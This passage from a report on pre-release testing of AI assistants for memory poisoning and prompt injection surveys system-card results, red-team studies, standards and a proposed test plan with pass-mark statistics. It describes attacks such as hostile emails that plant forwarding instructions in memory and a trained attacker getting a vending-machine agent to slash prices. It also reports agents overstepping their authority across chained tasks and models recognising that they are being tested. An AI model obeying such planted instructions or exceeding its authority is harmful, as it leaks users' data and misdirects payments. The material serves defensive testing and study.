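Budget explains much of this. *Trojan Hippo* combines four memory designs with either no defence or one of four defences, and 18 of the 20 combinations are valid. Testing each on five topics takes 90 searches per model, not counting the control without memory, and each search runs the whole assistant many times. Piet and colleagues ran these searches for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-mini but judged them too expensive for GPT-5.

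To test whether the attack transferred between models, the researchers used the emails from the GPT-5-mini tests, unchanged, on GPT-5 with no defence in place. With conversation search, the attack succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 80% on GPT-5-mini. With Mem0, its success rate fell from 85% to 0%. The researchers think Mem0 and the saved list require more precisely worded payloads, tuned to the target model.

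The 70% is a useful warning that an attacker can develop a payload on a cheap model and use it on an expensive one. The 0% is much harder to interpret, because GPT-5 may resist the attack with Mem0, or the emails may have been wrong for it. The test also does not show how well any of the four defences would work on GPT-5.

In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, a template developed on GLM-4.7-Flash got GPT-5.5 to store almost every false memory, which shows that a cheap search can find attacks that also work on a different model. A tester with limited money can start the same way, using a small model to find promising attacks, and then spend the rest of the budget revising the best few against the actual product. If those still fail, the tester should report how many revisions the attacks went through, so that a developer can tell a thorough search from a brief one.

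## How developers and public institutes test today

Large AI companies usually publish a system card, a report on pre-release tests, with each new model. OpenAI's cards from 2025 and 2026 include detailed results on prompt injection, some of them from an attacking program that learns from its failures. But their sections on robustness don't report how often injected instructions are saved to memory, or give results for attacks that arrive in one session and take effect in another.

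OpenAI may have run such tests without publishing them. It says its public account of the safeguards on one recent product summarizes an internal report, which contains further details that might help attackers. However, customers and outside researchers can rely only on what a developer publishes.

### Launching an agent with memory switched off

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites, run code and read from connected services such as Google Drive. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists OpenAI's protections against prompt injection. One was to disable ChatGPT's memory at launch, because attackers might use injected instructions to steal data from it. OpenAI added that it might revisit the decision.

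The stated concern was theft of what the memory already held, not the planting of anything new. Turning memory off presumably prevented both.

The test results in the same card make the decision easy to understand. The table compares how often the model and Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, resisted attacks.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator, running on o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring planted instructions, text browser | 99.5% | not given |
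| Ignoring planted instructions, visual browser | 95% | 89% |
| Protecting data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
| Protecting data the agent would first have to fetch | 67% | 75% |

The model failed to protect data already in the conversation in 22% of cases. Saved memories are this kind of data once the harness loads them into the context window. The model also did slightly worse than Operator on both theft tests. The tests used difficult cases based on attacks that red teamers had found, and they ran the model without its surrounding monitors and filters, so the real product would have leaked less often.

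OpenAI also limited the agent's outbound tools. The agent had to ask for confirmation before certain actions, such as completing a purchase or sending an email, and its code-running tool could make only restricted network requests. In tests, the agent asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate. Several outside security companies also attacked the agent, but OpenAI did not publish the details.

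### A program trained to attack

Human red teams are slow, and OpenAI wanted far more attacks than people could write. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a language model that the company trained to attack its other models. The training works roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI sets up a scenario, such as an agent reading email. It specifies which text GPT-Red controls and what counts as a successful attack.
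2. GPT-Red writes an attack, observes how the defending model responds, and tries again.
3. The training rewards GPT-Red when the attack succeeds. It rewards the defender for resisting the attack and completing the user's original task.
4. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks to earn its reward.

Training an attacker and a defender together is called self-play. The search programs in *Trojan Hippo* and the sleeper memory poisoning study revise the text of an attack but leave the attacking model unchanged. GPT-Red's weights change during training, so it can apply what it learned to new scenarios. Rewarding the defender for finishing its task discourages it from becoming safe by refusing everything.

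OpenAI had GPT-Red and human red teamers attack GPT-5.1, an older model, in scenarios GPT-Red had not been trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. This is strong evidence that GPT-Red finds attacks people miss, but it doesn't show how the two compare given the same time or money.

GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It first practised on a simulation, where it could see the agent's tool calls, and then used its best attack on the live agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This supports the argument that a well-informed attacker is realistic, because an attack developed on a simulation worked on the live agent.

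OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. An early version of GPT-Red had found a kind of attack that imitates the model's own reasoning. These attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, but work less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family.

GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that take several turns, as Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *GPT-Red*. This is its main limitation for testing memory. An attacker can plant a false memory with one message, but GPT-Red would learn to do this well only if a scenario kept the memory store, opened a new session and rewarded it for what happened there. Nothing in the method rules out such a scenario. In OpenAI's examples, GPT-Red might control part of a local file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool,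 and any of these could carry a payload into memory.

### What 0.05% and 3.77% count

On August 3, 2026, OpenAI added GPT-Red's results to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The results cover direct attacks, where the user tries to override the developer's instructions, and indirect attacks, where hostile text arrives through a tool, as when a web page or email poisons memory.

Sol, the largest model, failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on the mid-sized Terra and 2.94% on the small Luna. On Sol, an indirect attack was about 75 times as likely to succeed as a direct one. OpenAI gives a matching resistance rate of 96.23% for Sol in a later card.

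Both percentages are the number of successful attacks divided by the number of times GPT-Red queried the model. They are averages per attempt, and an attacker can make many attempts. If each had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack has a 3.77% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 15 succeeds is about 44%. The true figure would normally be lower, because a scenario that resists one attack is more likely to resist the next. Developers should still publish the number of attempts as well as the average success rate, because the chance of at least one success depends on both.

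OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports both the average success rate of attacks and the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. When GPT-Red was the attacker, the average success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77% on Sol to 0.21% on Astra. The security company Gray Swan also tested both models with 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% on Sol to 8.5% on Astra.

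The two tests give different estimates of how much Astra improved. The attack success rate fell by a factor of 18 in GPT-Red's test but only about three in Gray Swan's, even though the version Gray Swan tested had extra safeguards switched on. This may be partly because OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red's attacks and then tests them with GPT-Red. The test scenarios are separate, but the attacker still tends to attack in the same ways. A developer that relies on its own trained attacker therefore needs a second one that played no part in the training. OpenAI used one for jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get forbidden help from a model. Half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak test set came from an attacker that had supplied no training data.

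Gray Swan's attacks are also limited because people wrote them for competitions in early 2026, before Astra's release, and nobody had revised them in response to Astra. The 8.5% is therefore an estimate for repeated attempts with known attacks, not for an adaptive attack on Astra.

### The version that people chat with

ChatGPT's memory feature is used in ordinary conversations, but OpenAI published results from its most demanding injection tests for other versions of the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) covers new versions of Sol and Luna for everyday chat, released on August 6. ChatGPT Work and Codex kept the July versions, the ones GPT-Red had attacked.

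For the August versions, OpenAI reports only two older tests of known attacks, one with attacks hidden in the output of connected services and the other in the output of search and other tools. It describes the results as on par with those of the previous chat models. A month later, in the Astra card, OpenAI retired both tests because recent models score too highly on them for the results to be useful. The July version of Sol resisted every attack in the connected services test but only 91.0% of those in the search and tools test.

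The August results are therefore weak evidence of how well ChatGPT resists an attacker who revises a payload against it. OpenAI may have run GPT-Red on the chat versions without saying so. On October 7, it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for the next update of these models. Its robustness headings cover jailbreaks and prompt injection, and none mentions memory.

### Agents that never stop working

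OpenAI came closest to testing memory when it launched dots, always-on agents that each have their own computer and browser in the cloud. It added an appendix on dots to the Astra card on September 29, 2026. A dot handles recurring work and follows up by email, text message and Slack. It reads new messages without waiting for a request, so an attacker has many chances to reach it.

OpenAI used GPT-Red to write hostile emails that tried to make a dot reveal private information, forward mail or divert payments. GPT-Red knew the dot's tools, its task and its rules for asking permission. In one test, repeated 100 times, each dot received 500 emails, of which 166 were attacks. OpenAI counted no successes among the 16,600 attacks. If the runs are independent, the true share of runs with a successful attack could still be up to about 3%.

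In another test, GPT-Red repeatedly revised a single email, using the dot's replies and tool calls as feedback. None of the 2,638 attempts succeeded, but each started with a fresh context that excluded the earlier hostile emails. This is a sound way to compare one email with the next, but a memory test has to keep anything an earlier email might have left behind.

The scoring may also have missed poisoned memories, since OpenAI's examples of success are all harmful actions. If a dot stored a false bank account number from an email but didn't use it until the next invoice, a test that checked only for harmful actions could have recorded the attack as a failure.

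Human testers had more success than GPT-Red. They found that dots generally resisted hidden instructions and hostile attachments, but their first round exposed problems with how dots disclosed sensitive information and asked for confirmation. After OpenAI changed the confirmation rules, the problems did not recur in the selected scenarios it repeated. OpenAI acknowledges that known vulnerabilities remain, but says exploiting them typically takes a lot of preparation and either a very permissive user or advanced techniques that involve several services at once. The ChatGPT attack that combined a shared file, a memory and a connector used similar techniques. OpenAI does not publish how many attacks the human testers tried or how many worked, so the only available success rates are the zeros from the automated tests, which are too optimistic on their own.

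The appendix also describes a test of long-term behaviour without an attacker. A dot completed one task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one, all in the same environment. What it was allowed to do often changed between tasks without the user saying so. With five intermediate tasks, the dot moderately overstepped its authority in 8.6% of samples, for example by carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten, the share rose to 19.7%. OpenAI saw no severe violations.

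Al-Tawaha and colleagues raised a similar concern in their work on harmless memories. The rise also means a test of two or three tasks would have made dots look better than they are over a working week. OpenAI does not say whether each task in the chain began with an empty context window, so the result could reflect a long conversation rather than stored memory.

### Harm through outbound tools

Two tests in the main part of the Astra card measure what an agent might do after receiving a bad instruction. In the more direct test, OpenAI saved a message board in the agent's browser before the task began. Its posts urged the agent to disclose private information or approve improper access. Among the runs in which the agent found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% and Astra in none.

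Here the tester planted the payload directly, as in *Bad Memory*, so the result is closer to a use rate than to the success rate of a complete attack. The result also varies within one family of models. GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI released later in September for ChatGPT Work and Codex, followed the instructions in 11% of such runs. A flagship model's result does not reliably predict the result for the cheaper model that a product may run on.

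The other test placed the model in realistic office software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Sending data where it should not go was among the most common failures. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 14.1% of tasks, and in 8.8% when it had rules about when to ask the user for confirmation. For Astra, the rate was 4.3% without the rules and 4.5% with them. If confirmation rules don't reduce a model's data leaks in ordinary work, they can't be the only safeguard against a poisoned memory that leads the model to send an email.

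The models may behave well in tests partly because they recognise that they are being tested. When OpenAI replayed coding tasks from its own staff, Astra's reasoning showed signs of this recognition in 8.83% of cases, compared with 0.75% in the original conversations. OpenAI did not measure this for the email attacks.

### Six questions about OpenAI's published tests

The table covers what OpenAI reports on prompt injection in these cards, along with the task-chain test for dots. "Not reported" means OpenAI published no such result there.

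| Question | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | GPT-5.6, July 2026, with August addition | GPT-5.6 for chat, August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Dots, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection through tools or web content? | Yes | Yes | Yes, known attacks | Yes | Yes, mainly email |
| Writing to memory? | Memory was off | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Effects in a later session? | Memory was off | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Chains of tasks, with no attacker |
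| Adaptive attacker? | Human red teams, results not published | Yes, GPT-Red | Not reported for injection | Yes, GPT-Red | Yes, GPT-Red and people |
| Success over repeated attempts? | Not reported | Average per attempt only | Not reported for injection | Yes, up to 15 attempts | Yes, with no successes |
| Rates published? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Automated tests only |

Between 2025 and 2026, OpenAI switched from publishing results on fixed challenge sets to publishing results from attackers that adapt and try repeatedly. The row on writing to memory did not change, although OpenAI's redesigned memory began to reach users in June 2026. Pulipaka and colleagues found write rates above 90% on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 when the models saved their own memories. Sol resists injected instructions better than its predecessors, so its write rate may well be lower. But a false fact about the user need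 not look like an instruction, and OpenAI has not published how often Sol saves such facts.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic has used an adaptive attacker to test for prompt injection since at least 2025. For its browser extension, the attacker was a program that combines techniques known to work and gets 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic reports the share of individual attempts that succeed, so its figures, like OpenAI's averages, do not give the chance that at least one of the 100 succeeds.

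Results on prompt injection tests have improved quickly. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, made its largest safety gains over Opus 4.8 in resisting injection during coding, computer use and browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that the success rate after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. The data don't fully support the headline, since zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%.

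Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every published injection test, but also warns that it is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in at least some settings. Anthropic ran its agent tests on Opus 5.5 without the extra safeguards that protect its products, so these tests measure the model rather than the whole system.

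When Anthropic extended Claude's memory to individual subscribers in October 2025, it described its tests of the feature mainly in terms of wellbeing. It had checked whether memory could reinforce harmful patterns in conversations or make Claude too accommodating. It had also checked whether memory could help people get around Claude's safeguards. That check is closer to security testing, but it covers a different risk from memory poisoning, in which the user is the victim rather than the attacker.

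In Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*, outside researcher Johann Rehberger describes giving Claude a ChatGPT-made image with hostile instructions embedded in it. The instructions hijacked Opus 4.7 as it analysed the image. Rehberger had paid for a new account for the test because his main one was full of earlier attacks. Claude uses past conversations and stored memories in its replies and updates a summary of the user daily, so that history would have made the results hard to interpret. Anthropic could create clean accounts in bulk and also test accounts with months of ordinary use, which an outsider would need months to build.

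The clearest recent figures for Google come from Gray Swan's public comparison of models, which the company says it funds itself. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives Gemini 4 Argon a 2.3% chance of compromise across 15 injection attacks, the best result in the comparison. The worst was 94.3%, for a model from Nvidia. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that builds an assistant on an open model may therefore start with much weaker protection against injection. However, these results cover only injection, and an assistant's write rate also depends on its memory code.

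### Microsoft's email assistant

Among developers, Microsoft has published the most direct test of memory poisoning. In April 2025 its AI red team released a paper on how AI agents fail, with a case study of an email assistant that could save and look up memories. The researchers sent the assistant an email telling it to remember to forward certain messages to the attacker. The assistant stored the instruction and later acted on it.

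The attack worked in about 40% of attempts at first, often failing because the assistant didn't check its memory before answering an email. When the researchers changed its prompt to encourage it to check, the success rate rose to more than 80%. Xie and colleagues later found the same bottleneck in other agents. A developer could make the same change to make an assistant more helpful, and double the success rate of an attack already stored in its memory.

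The case study demonstrates the weakness in one assistant and does not measure how vulnerable Copilot is. Microsoft later made fixes to Copilot's memory after reports by Rehberger and Varonis, which shows that the same kind of weakness also existed in products.

### AgentDojo and the public institutes

Much public testing of agents builds on AgentDojo, a benchmark that researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024. It simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and a Slack workspace, with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. Each test case pairs a user task with a hostile instruction hidden in a tool's output. A program checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it followed the hidden instruction.

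This design makes scoring reliable because it checks for a changed calendar or a completed bank transfer instead of relying on another model's opinion. But every case starts from a clean environment and ends with a single task, so an agent could save a payload in every case and still get a perfect security score. In an experiment by Torres and colleagues, assistants readily stored AgentDojo payloads but seldom acted on them later. This shows that such a benchmark needs payloads that suit the later session as well as a memory store.

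In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used AgentDojo to test an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Red teamers working with the UK's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that agent, and the best one succeeded in 81%. The US institute also repeated attacks, because an attack that fails once may succeed the next time. Over 25 attempts, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

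These tests are old by the standards of current models, but they showed that a fixed set of attacks can badly understate the risk, and so can a single attempt. OpenAI's later cards reflect both points. The tests also show that an institute can contribute attacks the developer did not choose. According to VentureBeat, more than one large developer names the UK institute as an outside tester. The institutes' hijacking tests measured harm within a single session, as AgentDojo does. To cover memory, the institutes would need access to the memory store, or at least to accounts they can reset between trials.

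### Open tools and bug reports

Smaller companies can automate some of this work with free software. Microsoft's PyRIT lets a tester write attack strategies and scoring rules as code, and promptfoo includes ready-made attacks, one of them for memory poisoning. These tools can send thousands of prompts automatically, but the tester still has to connect them to the real product, end one session and open another, and check what the product stored in memory.

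Tools of this kind can also find weaknesses that short tests miss. According to VentureBeat, promptfoo's test of GPT-5.2 found that jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% of the time over several turns. That test concerned users seeking forbidden help, so its success rates do not apply to attacks on memory. Memory attacks might also succeed more often over several turns, however, because some of them, such as the delayed attack on Gemini, need more than one turn.

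After release, developers depend partly on outsiders who report flaws, sometimes for a reward. How a company classifies a report affects whether anyone fixes the flaw and whether the researcher reports the next one. Companies have treated reports of memory flaws inconsistently. OpenAI closed Rehberger's first report as a model safety issue but fixed the flaws that Radware reported, which included ways to steal data. Google rated a false memory in Gemini as low risk, while the flaw in Copilot's memory received a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

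The harm each researcher demonstrated may explain some of the difference, because stolen data is easier to recognise as a security failure than a false preference saved to memory. But the harm a researcher can demonstrate depends on the tools the chatbot has at the time. A company that dismisses a report of a memory write because the chatbot can't send data out of the chat will have to reconsider the report when it adds email.

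Developers can also turn old vulnerability reports into tests for the next release. OpenAI already does this for jailbreaks, and checked Astra against jailbreaks that testers had found in earlier rounds. The same practice would suit memory features, where several fixes have closed the reported route but left another open.

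## What a release test should cover and when it should block a launch

Several organisations now tell developers to test for memory poisoning, but none of their main lists specifies how many attempts a test needs or what result should stop a launch. Developers have to set their own pass mark, using simple statistics and a judgement about how much harm is acceptable.

### Standards and checklists

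The best-known list comes from OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes guidance on software security. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, launched in December 2025, covers memory and context poisoning in entry ASI06 (OWASP, 2025). Velida's *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents* goes through the entry's nine guidelines, which include scanning memories before storage, separating users, recording sources and expiring unverified entries. One guideline is to "perform adversarial tests", but it doesn't specify a number of attempts or a pass mark.

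Velida checked his own health assistant against the guidelines and found that it had no such tests. He proposes one that loads a poisoned conversation history and checks whether the assistant still advises users to consult a healthcare provider. The test would show whether the assistant acts on a poisoned memory, but not whether an attacker could get one stored.

In *OWASP / Agentic Top 10*, the company LatticeFlow tries to turn OWASP's list into pass-or-fail checks for agents built on Anthropic's platform. It divides ASI06 into four controls, but only one has checks. The first of its two checks scans the memory store for hostile or sensitive content. The second always fails because the platform doesn't support the relevant safeguard. A new agent with an empty store would pass the scan even if an email could easily poison its memory.

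MITRE, an American non-profit, catalogues attacks on AI systems in a database called ATLAS. One of these attacks, AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080), has two variants. *Memory* covers changes that persist into future chats, and *Thread* covers instructions that persist within one long conversation. ATLAS gives testers a common name for the attack but doesn't include a test for it.

*Untested Memory Persistence Attacks*, an entry in Pillar Security's list of AI risks, SAIL 2.0, is the most relevant source because it treats the lack of testing as the risk. In its example, a red team tested only single sessions, although an attacker could poison a memory store shared by all later sessions. The entry recommends injecting hostile content in one session, testing in another, and checking the memory over time. It does not set a pass mark.

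The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published a longer guide in August 2025. According to a third-party summary, *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, one of the guide's 12 threat categories covers memory, including poisoning and leaks between sessions. Suggested measurements include the share of attacks that succeed and the time taken to contain a weakness. The summary doesn't include a threshold that a product must meet.

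The Cloud Security Alliance tried to automate memory-poisoning tests with PyRIT, a free tool from Microsoft. Its 2025 review draft included 20 memory-poisoning prompts. In the draft's worked example, the prompts make false claims about permissions the agent received in the past, and PyRIT records whether the model refuses within five turns. Nothing has to enter a memory store, so the example tests whether a model accepts a false claim during one conversation. The published version, *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), acknowledges that PyRIT doesn't natively model an agent's state or tool use, and that any agent memory in these tests is simulated.

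All these lists are voluntary, as is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, but the EU AI Act is law. Pillar Security links its entry to Article 15(5) of the Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. That wording is broad enough to include memory poisoning, but the link is Pillar Security's own interpretation. The article sets no pass mark. Its duties do not apply yet, and when they do, they will cover only high-risk systems, which usually excludes ordinary personal assistants.

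### A test plan for one assistant

Suppose a company plans to release an assistant that reads email and web pages, keeps a list of memories and can send messages. Every night, a background process rewrites the assistant's summary of the user. The test plan starts with the routes an attack could take.

| What varies | Values to test |
|---|---|
| Entry point | Email text; email attachment; web page; link with a pre-filled request |
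| Memory targeted | Saved list; nightly summary |
| Trigger | Any related request; a private topic such as tax; a phrase in a later email; an ordinary reply from the user |
| Harm and outbound tool | Biased advice, with no tool; private data sent in a message; private data sent in a web request; a message based on a false fact, such as a wrong bank account |

These values give 4 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 128 combinations. Testing all of them thoroughly would take a lot of work, but 16 well-chosen combinations can cover every pair of values. For example, one of the 16 will pair attachments with the tax trigger. Software testers often use this method, called pairwise testing, because many faults depend on only two conditions.

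Pairwise testing will miss some memory attacks, such as Radware's attack on ChatGPT, which needed a particular sequence of tools. The company should therefore also let an attacking program search freely across all the routes, and should test payloads split between several emails.

Here is one attempt, in which an attachment targets the nightly summary, waits for a question about tax and steals data through a web request:

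1. The tester fills an account with several months of invented but ordinary use, including tax figures and correct memories about tax.
2. The tester makes two copies of the account. One receives the hostile attachment, and the other receives the same attachment without the payload.
3. In each copy, the simulated user asks for a summary of the attachment and answers any question the assistant asks.
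4. The session ends. The tester compares the two memory stores, waits for the nightly process to run, and compares them again.
5. Each copy handles a number of ordinary tasks in new sessions.
6. In another new session, the user asks for help with a tax return. The harness logs the retrieved memories, the answer and all outgoing traffic.
7. The tester discards both copies, so that nothing carries over into the next attempt.

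Some attempts should begin with an almost empty account instead, to represent a new user.

The plan also has to cover the controls around the memory. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) sets out five design principles, each of which a tester can turn into a test.

| Microsoft's principle | Test for this assistant | Result that blocks the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Establish intent and source before saving | Supply the same false preference through the user and through a web page | The records don't show which came from the page |
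| Enforce boundaries outside the model | Store an invented secret in one account and ask for it from another | The secret appears even once |
| Treat retrieval as a risk decision | Store payment details that have an expiry date, then ask for a payment after that date | The assistant uses the old details without a warning |
| Let security teams see the whole life of a memory | Give an investigator the logs but not the payload | The investigator can't find the entry and its source |
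| Keep users in control | Delete an entry, let the nightly process run, and ask related questions | The deleted entry still affects the answers |

To test separation between users, the tester should also try a group conversation. MITRE warns that one hostile message can affect several people in a shared thread. After one member introduces a payload, the tester should open private sessions for the others and check whether the payload has reached their saved memories.

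A single leak between accounts should block the launch. Ordinary access controls can prevent such leaks whatever the model does, so one leak means a control is missing or broken. Whether a language model resists hostile text is a matter of probability, so a test of it needs a success rate and a sample size.

The exercise with the investigator should have a time limit, since the attack can continue during the search. Microsoft says memory attacks are harder to investigate because their effects appear outside the original context. In April, the documentation for Microsoft 365 Copilot said it did not record memory updates in a company's audit logs, but by June 2026 it did. These logs help, but the investigator also needs to trace an update back to the email or web page that caused it. Microsoft describes full traceability as a goal.

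### How many attempts are enough

A clean test of n attempts rules out success rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. If the attempts are independent, the exact limit is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an attack fails in all 20 test attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 13.9%, at 95% confidence. A test of that size can find a serious weakness, but it can't show that a product is safe. Bringing the upper limit below 1% takes 299 attempts without a success.

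Even 1% can be too high for a product that reads a lot of hostile material. An exposure here means one occasion on which the assistant processes a payload. If each exposure has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 exposures is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

| Clean attempts in the test | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one success in 100 exposures at that rate |
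|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | over 99.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 99.3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |

To show that a user's risk is low, the company therefore has to run far more attempts than the user will have exposures. If k is the number of exposures and r the highest acceptable chance of at least one success, the number of clean attempts needed is

n = k · ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

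For k = 100 exposures and a 5% risk, n is about 5,800. Nobody knows how many payloads a typical user will encounter, so the company has to estimate k and publish its estimate.

The calculation also depends on the attempts being independent. Suppose a tester writes 15 payloads and runs each one 20 times. If a payload fails once, it will probably fail again, so the 300 runs contain less information than 300 different payloads would. Statisticians estimate the effective number of attempts as

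n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs per payload and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 29 independent ones, and the highest rate not ruled out rises from 1% to about 10%. The tester can estimate ρ from earlier tests in which some attacks succeeded.

Combining results from different entry points creates a similar problem. If the 300 attempts are divided equally among four entry points, each gets 75, and a weakness in one of them could have a success rate of up to 3.9%. The company should therefore run 300 attempts for each entry point that could lead to serious harm.

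An average rate can also hide one very effective payload. A 1% rate may mean that every payload works once in 100 tries, or that one payload in 100 works every time. An attacker who finds the payload that always works can send it to everybody. When an attack succeeds, the tester should run its payload at least 20 more times before calling the result rare.

A good product will sometimes fail a test that requires 300 clean attempts. If the true success rate of the attack is 0.1%, there is still a 26% chance of at least one success in 300 attempts. The tester can instead plan 473 attempts and allow one success, which also keeps the upper limit below 1%. The same product would pass this test about 92% of the time.

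The company has to choose the rule for blocking a launch before it sees any results. A product on which 1% of attacks succeed passes the 300-attempt test about 5% of the time, but if the company may run the test up to five times, the product has about a 22% chance of passing at least once. After a failure, the company should fix the product and test it again with new payloads.

A reasonable rule for this assistant would use later reach, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves the intended harm in any later session. The upper limit would be 1% for stolen data and for messages based on false facts, and 5% for biased advice. Testing four entry points against these limits would take 2,400 attempts for the two serious harms and 240 for biased advice. Another 320 would give each of the 16 initial combinations 20 attempts, for a total of about 3,000. OpenAI's email test of its dots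 agents included 16,600 attacks, so a large developer could run this many, although each memory attempt takes several sessions.

The 1% and 5% limits are judgements about acceptable harm, and a company could reasonably choose stricter ones. But testing alone can't establish very low rates, because ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attack attempts without one succeeding. For the most serious harms, the assistant also needs a control that works regardless of the model's output, such as a block on sending messages while untrusted memories are in context.

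### The case for blocking a launch

The argument for making a launch depend on these results has four factual premises:

1. Stored attacks can take effect after an ordinary test has ended.
2. Results from a single session don't reliably predict them.
3. The harm can continue until someone finds the stored entry.
4. Testing can find serious weaknesses before release.

The first premise is well supported. Researchers have shown it on real products, including ChatGPT and Copilot. In the *Trojan Hippo* experiments, payloads still worked after 100 harmless sessions.

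The second rests mainly on *MemoryDojo*, where an attack's immediate success poorly predicted its later success across models and memory systems. *MemoryDojo* tested only a few models, and a product that resists injection very well would probably store fewer payloads that look like instructions. A good single-session score is therefore some evidence of safety, but not enough to replace a memory test.

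Attacks on memory vary in how long they last. The entry that Varonis planted in Copilot survived a password change and stayed until the user deleted it. In other cases, payloads lost much of their effect as harmless memories built up. The developer can't count on payloads fading, because attackers will prefer ones that last.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because a test can't find a trigger that nobody thinks to try. However, the developer can compare the whole memory store before and after a hostile email without guessing the trigger. Outside researchers found many of the known flaws with ordinary accounts and no access to the store, so a developer with full access should be able to find similar flaws earlier.

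These premises show that a test is useful, but blocking a launch also requires a value judgement that preventing the harm is worth the delay. Suppose a million people use the assistant and each meets one hostile payload a year. If 1% of those payloads affect a later conversation, 10,000 people are affected. If the harm is a slightly biased restaurant recommendation, a warning and a quick fix may be enough. If it is a stolen tax return or a payment to a criminal, a delay of a few weeks is easy to justify. Users also can't protect themselves well, because the conversation may look normal when the attack arrives.

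The company should therefore hold back only the particular combination of memory and tools that fails the test for a serious harm. A single stored preference doesn't justify blocking a whole product.

### Would bug bounties be enough?

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws, usually in products already in use, and brings in ideas that a developer's own team lacks. Microsoft credits Johann Rehberger, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror with reports that informed its design of memory. Cisco's MemoryTrap attack on Claude Code also led to a fix. According to OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, version 2.1.50 of Claude Code stopped putting user memories in the system prompt, where they had carried high authority. The post's author, who co-leads the ASI06 entry and took part in the Cisco research, considers this the right fix for the path the researchers found.

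Bug bounties work better as a second check after pre-release testing, because users are exposed while they wait for a fix. OpenAI took almost 12 weeks to fix the flaws that Radware reported, and Microsoft took about eight months to fix those that Varonis reported. Fixing a flaw also doesn't necessarily remove memory entries that attackers have already planted.

### Products that change every week

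A company can't run 3,000 attempts for every small update, and it doesn't need to. It can match the test to what changed.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Wording or layout of the harness | A short automatic set, including past attacks |
| Memory writer or its prompt | Writing, the nightly summary and deletion |
| Retrieval method | Retrieval, later behaviour and separation between users |
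| New tool that reads outside content | All stages for the new entry point |
| New outbound tool | Serious harms, including those from memories already stored |
| New model | The full plan |

The short set could contain 60 attempts on the most dangerous routes. If an update raised the success rate to 5%, the set would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. At 1%, it would often produce none, so the company should still repeat the full plan at regular intervals. The Cloud Security Alliance likewise argues that red teaming must become continuous.

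Developers already run automatic tests when they change code, and the Alliance's study found that PyRIT can be part of that process. Once a team extends such a tool to work across sessions, each further test mainly requires computing time. A company that changes its assistant every week needs these tests more than one that changes it twice a year, because each update can undo an earlier fix.

### Few known attacks

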